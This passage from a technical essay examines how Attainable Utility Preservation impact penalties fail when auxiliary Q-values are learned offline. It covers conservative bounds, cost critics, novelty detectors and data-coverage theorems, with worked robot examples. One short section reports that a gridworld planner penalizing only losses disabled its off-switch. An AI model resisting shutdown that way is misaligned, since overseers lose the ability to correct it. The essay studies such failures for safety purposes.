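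If the reward for the delivery exceeds the penalty for leaving the recorded states, the robot incurs that penalty once and goes upstairs. The conservative term hasn't trained the value of any action there, including the no-op. Low values may carry over from similar recorded states, but even if they do so for both the no-op and the action compared with it, the difference between the two values can still be anything. The agent can also leave the recorded states without this penalty, through familiar actions that lead out gradually or by chance.

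The toll also depends on the no-op being in the data. A policy trained to maximize an auxiliary reward has no particular reason to do nothing, so it may never have taken the no-op in some recorded states. If the no-op's value falls to a floor of 0 in such a state while the other values stay about right, the penalty for an action is that action's auxiliary value. Stepping over the card then has a penalty of 10 and kicking it has a penalty of 4. An action that destroyed everything the agent could use would have no penalty, so the penalty would favor the behavior it should prevent.

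### Bounds on both sides

A penalty errs on the side of caution when it is too large, so the designer needs the largest difference that the evidence allows. Suppose the exact auxiliary value of the chosen action lies between $L_a$ and $U_a$, and that of the no-op between $L_\varnothing$ and $U_\varnothing$. The action's value exceeds the no-op's by at most $U_a-L_\varnothing$, and falls short of it by at most $U_\varnothing-L_a$. The exact penalty can therefore be no larger than

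$$\max\big(U_a-L_\varnothing,\;U_\varnothing-L_a\big)$$

If the designer knows only the intervals, this is the smallest safe figure for one auxiliary reward, because the two values could lie at opposite ends of their intervals. With several auxiliary rewards, the designer averages these maxima.

If an action has an exact value of 4 and an interval of [2, 6], and the no-op has an exact value of 10 and an interval of [7, 11], the true penalty is 6. The cautious penalty is the larger of 6 − 7 = −1 and 11 − 2 = 9, so it is 9. At best, CQL's simpler version supplies only the lower ends, 2 and 7. With auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1 and a γ of 0.97, the only upper bound left is the highest possible value, about 33. The cautious penalty is then 33 − 2 = 31, which is safe but nearly useless.

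Could a designer get the upper bounds by reversing the sign of CQL's conservative term? The sampling error in Kumar and colleagues' proofs is symmetrical, which helps. With high probability, one update based on the data differs from one based on the real environment by at most

$$\frac{C\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{n}}$$

in either direction, where *n* is the number of records of the state-action pair, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and C is a constant. A hundred records give an interval a tenth as wide as one record does. In a table, then, subtracting a margin from every target gives lower estimates and adding one gives upper estimates.

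But a true upper bound is harder to get than a lower one, because AUP's definition uses optimal values. Any policy's value is a lower bound on the optimal value, so a designer can get a lower bound from one well-recorded policy. An upper bound has to allow for every strategy, including untried ones. In the lobby, the auxiliary reward might be 0.3 per step, which makes waiting worth 10. Pressing the untried button could lead to a reward of 1 per step forever, and the robot could wait one step and then press it, so the upper bound on waiting is about 32. If the button were 100 steps away, discounting would reduce the bound to about 11.

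An untried action thus widens the intervals in every familiar state within a few dozen steps of it. The designer could instead define the penalty by what the auxiliary policy itself would earn after each of the two actions. Bounds on that policy's value don't have to allow for untried strategies, but the resulting penalty would miss damage that affects only strategies better than the auxiliary policy.

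In a novel state, *n* is zero and the formula gives no bound. Kumar and colleagues substitute a constant of at least $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, about 67 here, which is larger than the whole range of possible values. Both intervals are then [0, 33], and every action except the no-op has a penalty of 33, or 3.3 after weighting, so the delivery robot stands still as soon as it gets upstairs. Without data, a penalty guaranteed not to be too small is the same for harmless and harmful steps.

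Unlike CQL, this guarantees that the policy does no worse on the exact AUP reward than permanent inaction. Where inaction is safe, that guarantee may justify getting much less work done.

In familiar states, the cautious penalty is consistently too high. Suppose a harmless step and the no-op both have a true value of 9 and an interval of [7, 11]. The cautious penalty is then 4, or 0.4 after weighting. The robot receives it on every step, so after three steps the total penalty exceeds the reward of 1 for delivering the cup.

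A tighter bound is possible when the two values share most of their uncertainty. For example, the designer might not know how long the run will last, which affects both values about equally. Separate intervals don't account for this. If the difference itself lay between −0.5 and 0.5, the weighted penalty would be only 0.05. This is another reason to learn the difference from the no-op directly, as Turner and colleagues suggest, although the learned difference would still need an error bound.

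### Penalizing only losses

A penalty on losses alone is easier to make cautious. The exact penalty is then $\max(0,\,Q^*(s,\varnothing)-Q^*(s,a))$, and the largest value consistent with the intervals is

$$\max(0,\;U_\varnothing-L_a)$$

This needs only an upper bound for the no-op's value and a lower bound for the value of each other action. CQL's simpler version could supply the lower bounds in recorded states. The no-op would need a separate estimate that errs high, as a cost critic should. If a single conservative network estimated both values, it would undervalue a no-op that is rare in the data, and the penalty would still miss losses, as it did for the kick.

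Low estimates can be dangerous for Tong and colleagues' agent, which penalizes only losses. Its Q-values can rise but never fall, so in a deterministic world its estimates for the no-op and the kick are both lower bounds. Suppose training has raised the no-op's value to only 3 of its true 10, while the kick has reached its true value of 4. The kick then looks like a gain of 1 and gets no penalty, though it is actually a loss of 6. Starting the no-op's estimate at the highest possible value and only letting it fall would err toward overestimating the loss.

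Counting only losses also reduces false penalties. If the two values have independent errors that average zero, the average false penalty for a harmless action is half as large as it would be with the absolute difference, because half of the errors look like gains and are not penalized.

In exchange, the designer gives up AUP's protection against gains in power. If disabling the off-switch has a value of 10 and waiting has a value of 4, the loss from disabling it is zero even with exact estimates. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the planner that penalized only losses did disable the switch.

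A designer might accept this for a warehouse robot that cannot interfere with its operators, and rely on other safeguards for shutdown. For an agent that could resist correction, the penalty on gains matters most, and making it cautious also requires an upper bound on the action's value and a lower bound on the no-op's.

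## Can the penalty be raised where the auxiliary values are unreliable?

Cautious bounds on both auxiliary values make the penalty too large even in familiar states. A designer could instead keep the learned values and raise the penalty only where they are based on little data. Researchers in safe and offline reinforcement learning have made similar corrections to predicted costs, task values and learned rewards. Turner and colleagues expected AUP to be compatible with safe reinforcement learning, but their SafeLife penalty included no such correction. The experiments below don't use an AUP penalty, so any conclusions about AUP are inferred from them.

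### Cost critics that err high

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, wanted robots to fail less often while they are still learning. Their agent receives a signal of 1 when it fails catastrophically, for example by falling over, and 0 otherwise. From this signal, a cost critic learns to predict the probability of failure after each action. To make the critic err high, the researchers reverse the sign of the conservative term in CQL, so the training loss becomes

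$$\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q_C(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q_C(s,a)]\big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q_C(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

Here $Q_C$ is the predicted probability of failure, π is the current policy and $\pi_\beta$ gives the frequencies of the recorded actions. If $Q_C$ were stored in a table, each update would add α(π/π_β − 1) to the target *y*. With the published α of 0.5, an action that the policy picks half the time would have 0.75 added to its predicted probability of failure if it makes up 20% of the records. If it makes up 80% of the records, it would have about 0.19 subtracted, so an action with a 15% risk would look perfectly safe.

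In practice this distortion was probably small, because the critic trained partly on the policy's own recent actions, which kept the two frequencies close. That may also be why values of α from 0.05 to 5 gave nearly the same performance.

Before acting, the agent draws an action from its policy and checks whether the predicted risk is below a threshold. If it isn't, the agent draws again, up to 100 times. If no draw passes, it takes the least risky one. With an allowed failure rate of 3% and γ = 0.99, the threshold is at most 0.0003, which is so strict that the agent must often have taken the least risky draw.

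The method was tested on five simulated tasks, including steering a car around traps, pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs. It led to up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or higher task reward. An alternative that measured risk with 20 separate critics also got close to zero failures, but later in training. Even with the allowed failure rate set to zero, the robots failed quite often for about the first 500 episodes because the critic was still inaccurate.

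The paper also proves a limit on the failure rate, but the proof says little about these experiments. In the worst case it considers, the critic must overestimate the risk by more than

$$\frac{2\gamma\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma}$$

where δ limits how much the policy changes in one update. At the published settings of γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, that is 28, and a probability can't exceed 1. The evidence that the method works is therefore the experiments.

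In *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) raise the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions only. They argue that simply reversing CQL, which raises the predicted cost of whatever action the policy picks, hurts performance when that action is familiar. Their method first trains a network to compress and reconstruct the recorded actions. If the policy proposes an action whose compressed code is unlike the usual ones, the method treats it as unfamiliar and raises its predicted cost until it exceeds 1.5 times the allowed limit.

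The method was tested on three simulated robots that had to avoid straining their motors. For each robot, half of the 2 million recorded steps came from a safe policy and half from a policy that earned more reward but exceeded the cost limit. The method stayed within the limit and earned more reward than BCQ or BEAR combined with an adjustable cost penalty. Its costs were sometimes well below the limit because the detector had misclassified some familiar actions as unfamiliar.

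In preliminary experiments, Xu and colleagues subtracted the raised cost from the task value, with an adjustable weight, and the method did not work well. They attribute this to the distortion, which can spread from unfamiliar actions to familiar ones near the edge of the data. They therefore use the cost critic as a gate, which sets an action's value to zero if its predicted cost is over the limit and otherwise leaves its task value unchanged. AUP also subtracts its penalty, so it might have the same problem. AUP could use a gate instead, but the no-op would always pass because its penalty is zero.

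Subtracting a learned cost can work in other settings. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy with a penalty based on learned reward and cost Q-functions, and this policy outperforms strong earlier methods across 38 tasks. But it also has to stay close to the behavior in its dataset, which an AUP agent with a new task can't always do.

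Raising a cost critic's prediction makes the agent more cautious, but raising an auxiliary value in AUP may not, because the penalty depends on the gap between the action's value and the no-op's. The designer would first need a network that predicts the size of this gap directly. The existing Q-network could supply the training targets wherever the auxiliary data cover both the action and the no-op. Elsewhere, an extra term in the loss would push the predicted gap up. Xu and colleagues check only whether the chosen action is familiar. In AUP, an unfamiliar no-op should also raise the penalty of every other action in that state, since each is compared with the no-op.

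Raising the cost of unfamiliar actions could make the delivery robot less likely to press the elevator button, but it wouldn't help much once the robot was upstairs. Xu and colleagues leave unfamiliar states out of their analysis because they train only on recorded ones. Their proof that the raised cost exceeds the limit also assumes that every unfamiliar action appears in the data at least occasionally.

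*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) generates artificial state-action pairs by sampling from a model of the data and perturbing the results. A classifier picks out the pairs that look unsafe or unfamiliar, and training then lowers their estimated reward and raises their estimated cost. The paper reports particularly good safety on standard offline tasks. For AUP, the artificial states would have to resemble the ones the penalized policy reaches. Small perturbations of the states the auxiliary policy saw would not produce, for example, a finished SafeLife board with long rows of gray cells.

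The designer could also apply the extra term in states that the penalized agent visits, since raising a prediction doesn't require a record of auxiliary returns. But without training targets to limit it, the predicted gap would rise to the designer's cap for both harmless and harmful actions.

Unreliable value estimates are easier to handle when the agent keeps learning. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li and Kooij, 2026) combines cautious cost estimates with exploration that controls the cost of collecting data. Its agent performed well in simulated navigation and driving tasks. Unlike a frozen auxiliary network, this agent can correct its cost estimates in the states it reaches.

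### Charging for disagreement

A designer can train several estimates and raise the penalty where they disagree, instead of training one estimate to err high. *Don't Trade Off Safety* does this for a cost critic, using the average estimate of several critics plus a multiple *k* of their standard deviation. The paper explains that costs need this more than rewards do, because an error in a reward critic is harmless as long as the critic still ranks the actions correctly, but an agent that underestimates a cost may do something unsafe. The AUP penalty is like a cost in this respect, because its size has to be right relative to the task reward.

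For AUP, any increase in the penalty should depend on how much the networks' estimates differ for the gap between the value of acting and the value of waiting, not for each value separately. Suppose one network values waiting at 50 and kicking the credit card at 44, and another gives 20 and 14. Their estimates of each value differ by 30, but both give a gap of −6, so there is no reason to raise the penalty.

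With five networks, the calculation might look like this for *k* = 1:

| Situation | Gaps from five networks | Average | Standard deviation | Penalty with charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kicking the card in a familiar room | −6, −5, −7, −6, −6 | −6 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Taking a step in a new room | −6, 4, 0, 9, −2 | 1 | 5.1 | 6.1 |

The extra term barely changes the penalty in familiar states, but it makes the penalty for a step in the new room almost as large as the penalty for kicking the card. The no-op needs no special exemption because every network gives it a gap of exactly zero.

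Using several networks would help even without raising the penalty. In an earlier example, independent errors produced an average false penalty of 5.6 for a harmless action. If the networks' errors are independent, averaging the signed gaps of ten networks before taking the absolute value reduces this to 1.8.

Auxiliary networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and then the extra penalty for disagreement disappears. If the networks drifted toward a constant in unfamiliar states, as Kang and colleagues' networks did, they would all drift toward the same constant, and their disagreement would shrink as the states became less familiar. Q-tables that all start at zero would agree exactly in every state the agent had never visited.

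The number of networks also matters. In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) measure uncertainty as half the difference between two Q-functions, because most offline methods already train two. (Their auxiliary policy is an adjusted copy of the agent's own policy and is unrelated to AUP.) They subtract this uncertainty from the average, which with their settings gives the lower of the two estimates. This takes almost no extra computation, but two networks can easily give similar estimates by chance.

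More networks don't guarantee a good result either. In the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, agents that used the lowest of ten estimates sometimes stopped learning.

In *MOPO* (2020), Yu, Thomas and colleagues trained several models of the environment on offline data, then trained the agent in them. They subtracted a penalty from the reward wherever the models' predictions of the next state were uncertain. In *MOReL* (2020), Kidambi and colleagues used a stricter rule. If the models' predictions of an action's result differed too much, the simulated episode ended there with a very low reward.

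These penalties for model disagreement suit an agent that trains inside learned models, since it could otherwise exploit their mistakes. The SafeLife agent trained in the real game, so it had no such mistakes to exploit, but its predictions of long-run auxiliary reward might have been wrong. The models may all agree on where a step will take the robot upstairs, because the floor there is just like the floor downstairs, even though nobody knows what the robot could achieve from there. Models can also disagree where the auxiliary values are accurate. A SafeLife spawner creates cells at random, for example, and models trained on limited data may disagree about where the next one will appear.

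To apply these methods to AUP, I would keep the form of their penalties but measure uncertainty about the gap between an action's auxiliary values and those of doing nothing. MOReL would then treat any action whose gap is too uncertain as if it ended the episode with a low reward.

### Detecting unfamiliar states

A novelty detector is a separate model that learns what the training data look like and scores how unusual each new input is, without using the auxiliary values. Unlike the cost critics, it can be useful in states far outside the data, where warnings about a frozen auxiliary network are most important.

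Detectors make confident mistakes too. In *Beyond Penalization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that models trained to estimate an input's probability often rate unfamiliar inputs as more probable than familiar ones. They instead use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data. The detector adds noise to an input, uses the network to remove it in one step, and measures how far the result is from the original. The network has learned to restore familiar inputs, so a large error suggests that the input is new. One such model checks actions and another checks states.

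Wang and colleagues first tested the diffusion detector on a toy task, in which an agent moves along a line between −10 and 10 and tries to reach 0. They scored every combination of position and step size with four methods. The diffusion detector separated familiar combinations from unfamiliar ones across the whole range. Measuring novelty by the disagreement among a set of models often misclassified unfamiliar combinations as familiar, even in a task this simple. A method that randomly switches off parts of one network also did poorly. A network that compresses and reconstructs its input, of the kind Xu and colleagues used, did better than both but struggled later on simulated robots.

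This is a useful warning about disagreement, although the researchers tested models of the environment, not Q-functions. They show the comparison as maps and give no error rates, so it's hard to tell how large the differences were.

The full method, DOSER, uses the detector to help an offline agent decide which values to lower. On nine datasets of walking and running robots, DOSER averaged 93.2, compared with 93.0 for the best earlier method in the table and 77.6 for CQL. The lead was larger on two tasks with a robotic hand, 83.6 to 72.7. These scores measure the agent's performance, so they are only indirect evidence about the detector.

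DOSER penalizes unfamiliar actions selectively. It predicts the state that an unfamiliar action leads to, and rewards the action if that state is familiar and at least as good as the one the best familiar action would lead to. A version that penalized all unfamiliar actions equally averaged 91.6 on the same nine datasets, 1.6 points below DOSER. DOSER's largest gain over that version on any one dataset was 4.2 points.

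DOSER penalizes any action that it predicts will lead to an unfamiliar state, on the grounds that value estimates there are unreliable. This flat penalty may interfere little with an offline agent's task, which the agent can usually do without entering such states. The same doesn't hold for AUP, where a robot may have to enter unfamiliar states to do its task, for example to make a delivery upstairs.

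AUP would need to train the state detector on the auxiliary policy's states and increase the penalty when the detector's score is high. The designer would have to choose the threshold for a high score. DOSER sets its threshold at a percentile of the scores in the training data, so it always labels some familiar inputs as new. At the 99th percentile, one familiar state in a hundred would raise the penalty, or about eight in a typical 780-step episode of AUP in append-still. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the best threshold was lower for narrow datasets, to catch unfamiliar actions, and higher for varied ones, to avoid false alarms.

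The detector should also receive more information than the Q-network does. If both receive the coarse camera image from the earlier example, neither will detect the card on the floor, but a detector with a sharper camera might. In SafeLife, the detector could use the game's full internal state.

Wang and colleagues say their method is limited by the accuracy of the detector and of the predicted next states, and by the computation it requires. For AUP, even a perfect detector would fall short because it measures whether a state is new, not whether the penalty there is wrong. For example, a room with new wallpaper is new, but the learned gap for stepping forward may be exactly right.

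### Lowering a learned reward away from the data

In AUP, one network's prediction of future reward becomes part of another agent's reward. *SR-Reward* (Azad, Padar and colleagues, 2025) is the closest analogue among these methods, and it teaches robots from demonstrations that include no rewards. A network learns a successor representation, which is a list of how much of each feature the demonstrator will encounter, with later encounters counting for less. It learns by bootstrapping, much as a Q-function does. The magnitude of this list is the reward for a separate offline agent, so the agent gets more reward for doing what the demonstrator often did.

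The network can overestimate this reward in places the demonstrator never went, which would draw the agent there. Azad and colleagues counter this with negative sampling:

1. They take a recorded state and action and add random noise to both.
2. They measure the distance *d* between the original and the noisy copy, using the network's own features.
3. They train the reward of the noisy copy toward the original reward multiplied by $e^{-d/\sigma^2}$.

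The parameter σ controls how fast the reward falls with distance. At σ = 0.3, the value used for robot arms, the reward drops to 37% at a distance of 0.09 and to 5% at 0.27.

The paper illustrates the effect in a small maze with ten demonstrations that all follow a similar path to the goal. Without negative sampling, the learned reward is high in parts of the maze that no demonstration visited, and adding negative sampling makes it much lower there. The paper shows this with colored maps and doesn't report the size of the errors.

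The learned reward also worked on harder tasks. Agents trained with it scored 71 at stacking cubes and 52 at turning a faucet, compared with 51 and 20 for agents that copied the demonstrator. In a hammering task, one algorithm scored 117 with the learned reward and 71 with the true one. Negative sampling helped on some tasks and made little difference on others. So a learned quantity much like a value can be a good reward for another agent, at least when that agent stays near the data.

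Azad and colleagues state that condition clearly. The noisy copies are all close to the demonstrations, so the method does nothing about overestimates farther away. They warn that an agent that learns by acting could reach such places and be misled by the inflated reward, so they tested only offline agents. The SafeLife agent did learn by acting, and its task led it away from the auxiliary data, so the warning applies to AUP with little change.

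Copying the method directly would make things worse. Reducing a reward gives an agent less reason to seek it, but the penalty depends on the gap between two auxiliary values, and reducing both shrinks that gap. If training cut both values to 37%, the values of 10 for waiting and 4 for kicking the card would become 3.7 and 1.5, and the gap would shrink from 6 to 2.2. The kick would look less harmful the farther the robot was from its data.

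The designer would have to train the gap toward a larger number instead, for example

$$|\text{gap}| + c\,\big(1-e^{-d/\sigma^2}\big)$$

where *c* is the largest charge. The noise would also need rethinking for SafeLife, where a cell can't be 3% alive. Switching a few cells on or off would produce legal boards, but a single cell can decide whether a whole pattern survives, so a board that is close in this sense may have very different auxiliary values.

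### The price of a cautious penalty

Excessive caution is a known problem in safe reinforcement learning. According to *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a leading method called FISOR keeps to tight cost limits but earns little reward. Bharadhwaj and colleagues found that stricter limits slowed their robots' learning. They also note that if a critic greatly overestimated risk, it would reject every action and the robot would stop. This is one reason they limit the search for a safe action to 100 draws.

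An AUP agent can stop even more easily, because the no-op is always available and never penalized. High penalty weights stopped the SafeLife agent from moving, and a large penalty for unfamiliarity would probably do the same, but only in new states.

Even a small charge can stop the robot from doing a task. Suppose the delivery robot must take 20 steps through unfamiliar rooms and earns a reward of 1 on the last one. With γ = 0.97, that reward is worth 0.56 when the robot sets out, and a charge of 1 on every step would have a discounted total of 15.2. The robot therefore makes the delivery only if the weighted charge is below about 0.037 per step. Kicking the credit card under the fridge has a weighted penalty of 0.6, so a charge large enough to make up for failing to penalize such a kick would be about 16 times the 0.037 limit.

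A flat charge also fails to tell harmful actions from harmless ones. In the earlier hallway example, the learned values wrongly gave the kick no penalty and gave the careful step over the card a penalty of 0.6. The table shows the robot's net reward for each action after adding a charge:

| Weighted charge | Wait | Kick the card | Step over it | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 | Kick |
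| 0.3, except on waiting | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 | Kick |
| 0.6, except on waiting | 0 | −0.1 | −0.7 | Wait |
| 0.6 on every action | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.7 | Kick |

Stepping over the card is the best choice, but no flat charge makes the robot do it. If waiting is exempt, a large enough charge prevents damage by making the robot do nothing. If waiting isn't exempt, the charge discourages the robot from entering the hallway but doesn't change what it prefers to do there. It also gives the robot a reason to leave quickly, so it might break down a door to get back to a familiar room.

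Penalizing disagreement about the gap is better in principle, because the added penalty can differ between actions. If the networks all predict a small gap for stepping over the card but their predictions for the kick differ, only the kick's penalty rises. This requires the networks' training to carry over to the new hallway, for instance because it resembles the old ones. In a truly novel state, their training gives no basis for telling the two actions apart.

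If the penalty includes an extra term for unreliable auxiliary values, the designer can somewhat limit how much that term interferes with the task. When λ rises slowly, as it did in SafeLife, a term inside the penalty grows with it, while a separate term would apply in full from the start and might keep the agent from ever finding the task reward. Capping the term would also prevent one strange state from outweighing everything else, but would remove the guarantee that the penalty is high enough.

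I think disagreement about the gap is the most promising of these corrections for moderately unfamiliar states, and a state detector is a sensible backup for states where the networks might agree on a wrong value. Neither can identify which actions are harmful in a completely unfamiliar state. Both are most useful when someone responds to the warning by checking the state or collecting auxiliary data there. New data can lower the penalty for harmless actions while keeping it for harmful ones. If the auxiliary networks and the detector stay frozen, a robot that stops at the top of the stairs because the floor is unfamiliar will stop there every time.

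## How much exploration data would accurate auxiliary values need?

The amount of new data needed to correct a wrong auxiliary value depends on the environment. In a small deterministic world, one record of every action in every state is enough, but there is no comparable rule for larger worlds. In the experiments closest to AUP, some value estimates were still on the wrong scale even with large exploration datasets.

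### Visiting a state is not enough

An auxiliary Q-value depends on what the agent could do next, so the data must also contain good later actions. Suppose the household robot earns one point of auxiliary reward for every step it spends on a charger, with γ = 0.9. The robot is at the door of a storeroom that has a charger inside. The auxiliary policy often came to this door and tried every action there, but it always went back to a charger in the hall afterward.

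If the robot waits one step and then walks to the storeroom's charger, it goes five steps without a point, so waiting is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. If it topples a shelf that blocks the way, it has to use the hall charger and goes ten steps without a point, so toppling the shelf is worth about 3.5. The exact penalty for toppling the shelf is 2.4. A Q-function that has learned only the route back to the hall gives both actions a value of 3.5, so the penalty is zero, even though the data contain both actions.

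Each auxiliary reward may need its own continuations. In a deterministic world with a Q-table, however, the rewards can share data, because one record of each state-action pair is enough for every reward (Fujimoto and colleagues, Theorem 2). A gridworld with 50 states and five actions would then need 250 records.

### A number for coverage

The limit on visit ratios that Angelotti and colleagues use is called the concentrability coefficient. The table gives this coefficient for two policies in the storeroom example. For simplicity, it is calculated here without actions, as the largest ratio between a policy's share of visits to a place and that place's share of the data.

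| Place | Share of the data | Policy that uses the hall charger | Policy that uses the storeroom charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 90% | 95% | 20% |
| Storeroom door | 9.9% | 5% | 10% |
| Inside the storeroom | 0.1% | 0% | 70% |
| Largest ratio | | 1.06 | 700 |

If the average error in the data is 0.01, the average error can therefore be at most about 0.011 under the hall policy, but as high as 7 under the storeroom policy.

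Theorists often require one coefficient that holds for every policy. In a deterministic world with N state-action pairs, all of which the agent can reach, this coefficient is at least N, because the rarest pair makes up at most 1/N of the data and some policy visits it with certainty. For the gridworld with 250 pairs, evenly spread data would give a coefficient of 250. SafeLife has billions of states, and its auxiliary policy took a million steps, so most states are missing from the data and the coefficient is infinite.

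### Finding one policy or valuing many

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) distinguishes control, which means finding a good policy, from prediction, which means estimating the return of a given policy. Control can succeed with much narrower data than prediction.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use a coefficient C\* that covers only the best policy. Their method subtracts a margin from the estimated value of each action, with a larger margin where there are fewer records, and then chooses the policy with the highest remaining value. Apart from logarithms and a factor that depends on γ, the policy falls short of the best one by at most about

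$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,C^*}{N}}$$

where S is the number of states and N the number of records. The number of records needed for a given guarantee therefore grows in proportion to C\*. In the storeroom example, the designer would need about 660 times as many if the best policy used the storeroom charger instead of the one in the hall.

This works because the data don't have to cover bad actions. The margin makes a rarely tried action look worse than it is, which does no harm if the action is bad anyway. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020), Jin, Yang and Wang drop the coverage assumption altogether. They prove that, when the environment is linear in known features, a pessimistic method finds essentially the best policy the dataset allows. That policy may still be poor if the data are poor. *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2022) adds that such methods often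 require choosing a degree of pessimism, and that their performance depends heavily on how tight the margins are.

The AUP penalty needs wider coverage because it uses the auxiliary values themselves, not just the policy they lead to. It needs these values after both the chosen action and the no-op, in every state the penalized policy might enter. With 30 auxiliary rewards, that could mean 60 different continuations from a single state.

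In principle, the data don't have to cover every policy. If they cover the best continuation well and the Q-values are in a table, then with high probability a pessimistic estimate is no higher than the exact value and no more than about twice the sum of the margins along that continuation below it. If the margins on the way to the storeroom charger add up to 0.15, the estimate for waiting lies between 5.6 and 5.9. But the designer doesn't know in advance which continuation is best or where the penalized policy will go, so in practice they have to try to cover nearly everything the agent could reach.

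Reward-free exploration has this aim. An agent gathers a dataset before anyone specifies a reward, and the dataset must be good enough to plan well for any reward that comes later. It must therefore include every state that some policy can reach with reasonable probability, since a later reward might depend on that state. According to Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, this costs an extra factor of S when values are in a table. For a single known reward, the number of episodes needed is roughly

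$$\frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where A is the number of actions, H the length of an episode and ε the allowed error. For 50 states, five actions, episodes of 20 steps and an error of 1 in a return of up to 20, that is about 2 million episodes. Covering every possible reward raises it to about 100 million.

These guarantees allow for the worst random environment of that size. Turner and colleagues' gridworld agents avoided most side effects after 6,000 episodes, so small and predictable worlds need far less data. But an amount of data that grows with the square of the number of states cannot be collected for SafeLife, where the network has to generalize from the states it was trained on.

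### When good features and broad data still fail

Even excellent features and broad data don't guarantee that a network will generalize correctly. The best-known proof is by Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* They describe each state-action pair by *d* numbers, called features, and make two generous assumptions:

- The Q-function of every policy is exactly a weighted sum of the features.
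- At each step of the episode, the data cover all directions in the space of features as evenly as possible.

These assumptions are enough to learn accurate values from a modest amount of data when predicting a single step ahead. Over H steps, however, any algorithm needs on the order of (*d*/2)ᴴ records in some environments to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error, where *d* is the number of features. With eight features, that is about a million records for ten steps and about a trillion for 20.

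In a simplified version of their hard case, as in the storeroom, the agent enters a state but the data contain no actions taken from it. Suppose four of the eight features describe the action the policy takes. In each well-recorded state, one of these four features is 1 and the others are 0, while in the unexplored state all four are ½. If each well-recorded state is worth *v* at the last step, the unexplored state must be worth 4 × ½*v* = 2*v*.

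Suppose every well-recorded state now leads to the unexplored state one step later. The well-recorded states at the step before are worth 2*v*, and the unexplored state at that step is worth 4*v*. The value doubles with each step back, so over ten steps a *v* of 0.001 grows to about 1. The algorithm can learn *v* only from the noisy rewards at the last step. If the noise is about 1 in size, it takes about a million records to tell 0.001 from zero.

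The environment is small, with two actions and a number of states roughly proportional to *d* × H, so recording both actions in every state would have taken little data. But a dataset can cover every direction in the feature space and still lack the state-action pairs that matter. Wang and colleagues conclude that accurate estimates require either data close to what the policy would produce or much stronger assumptions about the features.

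Later work ruled out some apparent ways around the problem. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, a 2021 paper by Dylan Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, describes a result by Amortila and colleagues showing that feature coverage can be insufficient even with only two states and infinitely many records. Concentrability, a stronger requirement, excludes this example because it requires the data to cover the state-action pairs themselves.

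Foster and colleagues prove that concentrability isn't enough either. In their hard case, the concentrability coefficient for all policies is at most 16, and the learner chooses between only two candidate Q-functions, which include the correct one for every policy. The number of records needed still grows without limit, at least with the cube root of the number of states. For a billion states, that is only about 1,000, up to a constant, so this bound alone wouldn't make data collection impractical at SafeLife's scale. The data in this example include states that no policy can reach, which create misleading patterns. When the data come only from policies that someone could run, the problem remains in a slightly weaker form.

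Completeness is a condition that does help. It requires that the network can exactly represent the result of a Q-learning update whenever the update's targets come from a function the network can represent. With completeness and concentrability, the number of records needed no longer depends directly on the number of states. However, adding a single function to the set the network can represent can break completeness. A larger network may therefore fail to satisfy it, even though it is more likely to be able to represent the right values.

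These theorems show that some environments are this hard, but not that SafeLife is one of them. They matter for AUP because a Q-network's last layer also computes a weighted sum of learned features. Showing that these features were ideal and that the auxiliary data covered them evenly would not be enough to show that the auxiliary values were accurate.

### One dataset for many rewards

In zero-shot reinforcement learning, an agent trains on a dataset without rewards and must then perform well for any reward the designer specifies, with no further learning. Like AUP, zero-shot reinforcement learning requires estimating values for many rewards from one exploration dataset.

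A leading approach, forward-backward representations (FB), starts from the successor measure $M(s,a,s^+)$. This is the discounted time that the agent will spend in each future state $s^+$ if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows a given policy. Multiplying the time in each state by the reward there gives the Q-value:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s^+} M(s,a,s^+)\,r(s^+)$$

In the credit-card example, the auxiliary values of 10 for waiting and 4 for kicking are the discounted times the card lies in the open.

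Storing this measure for every pair of states would take too much space, so FB learns two networks. The forward network F describes where an action leads, and the backward network B describes each destination. Their product approximates the successor measure, relative to how common the destination is in the data. For a new reward, the agent computes *z*, the average of *r*(*s*)B(*s*) over sampled states. This vector identifies both the reward and the policy for pursuing it. The Q-value is approximately F(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *z*.

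An AUP designer could use one pair of networks for all the auxiliary rewards. The gap for each reward would be

$$\big(F(s,a,z)-F(s,\varnothing,z)\big)\cdot z$$

This appears to be untested in published work. It would reduce the training needed, but an error in F could affect many auxiliary rewards at once, and averaging over those rewards might not remove the error.

Like other offline methods, FB suffers from extrapolation error. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023) trained FB on maze datasets of different sizes and quality. As the data became scarcer or less varied, the predicted Q-values rose, even though the resulting policies earned little reward.

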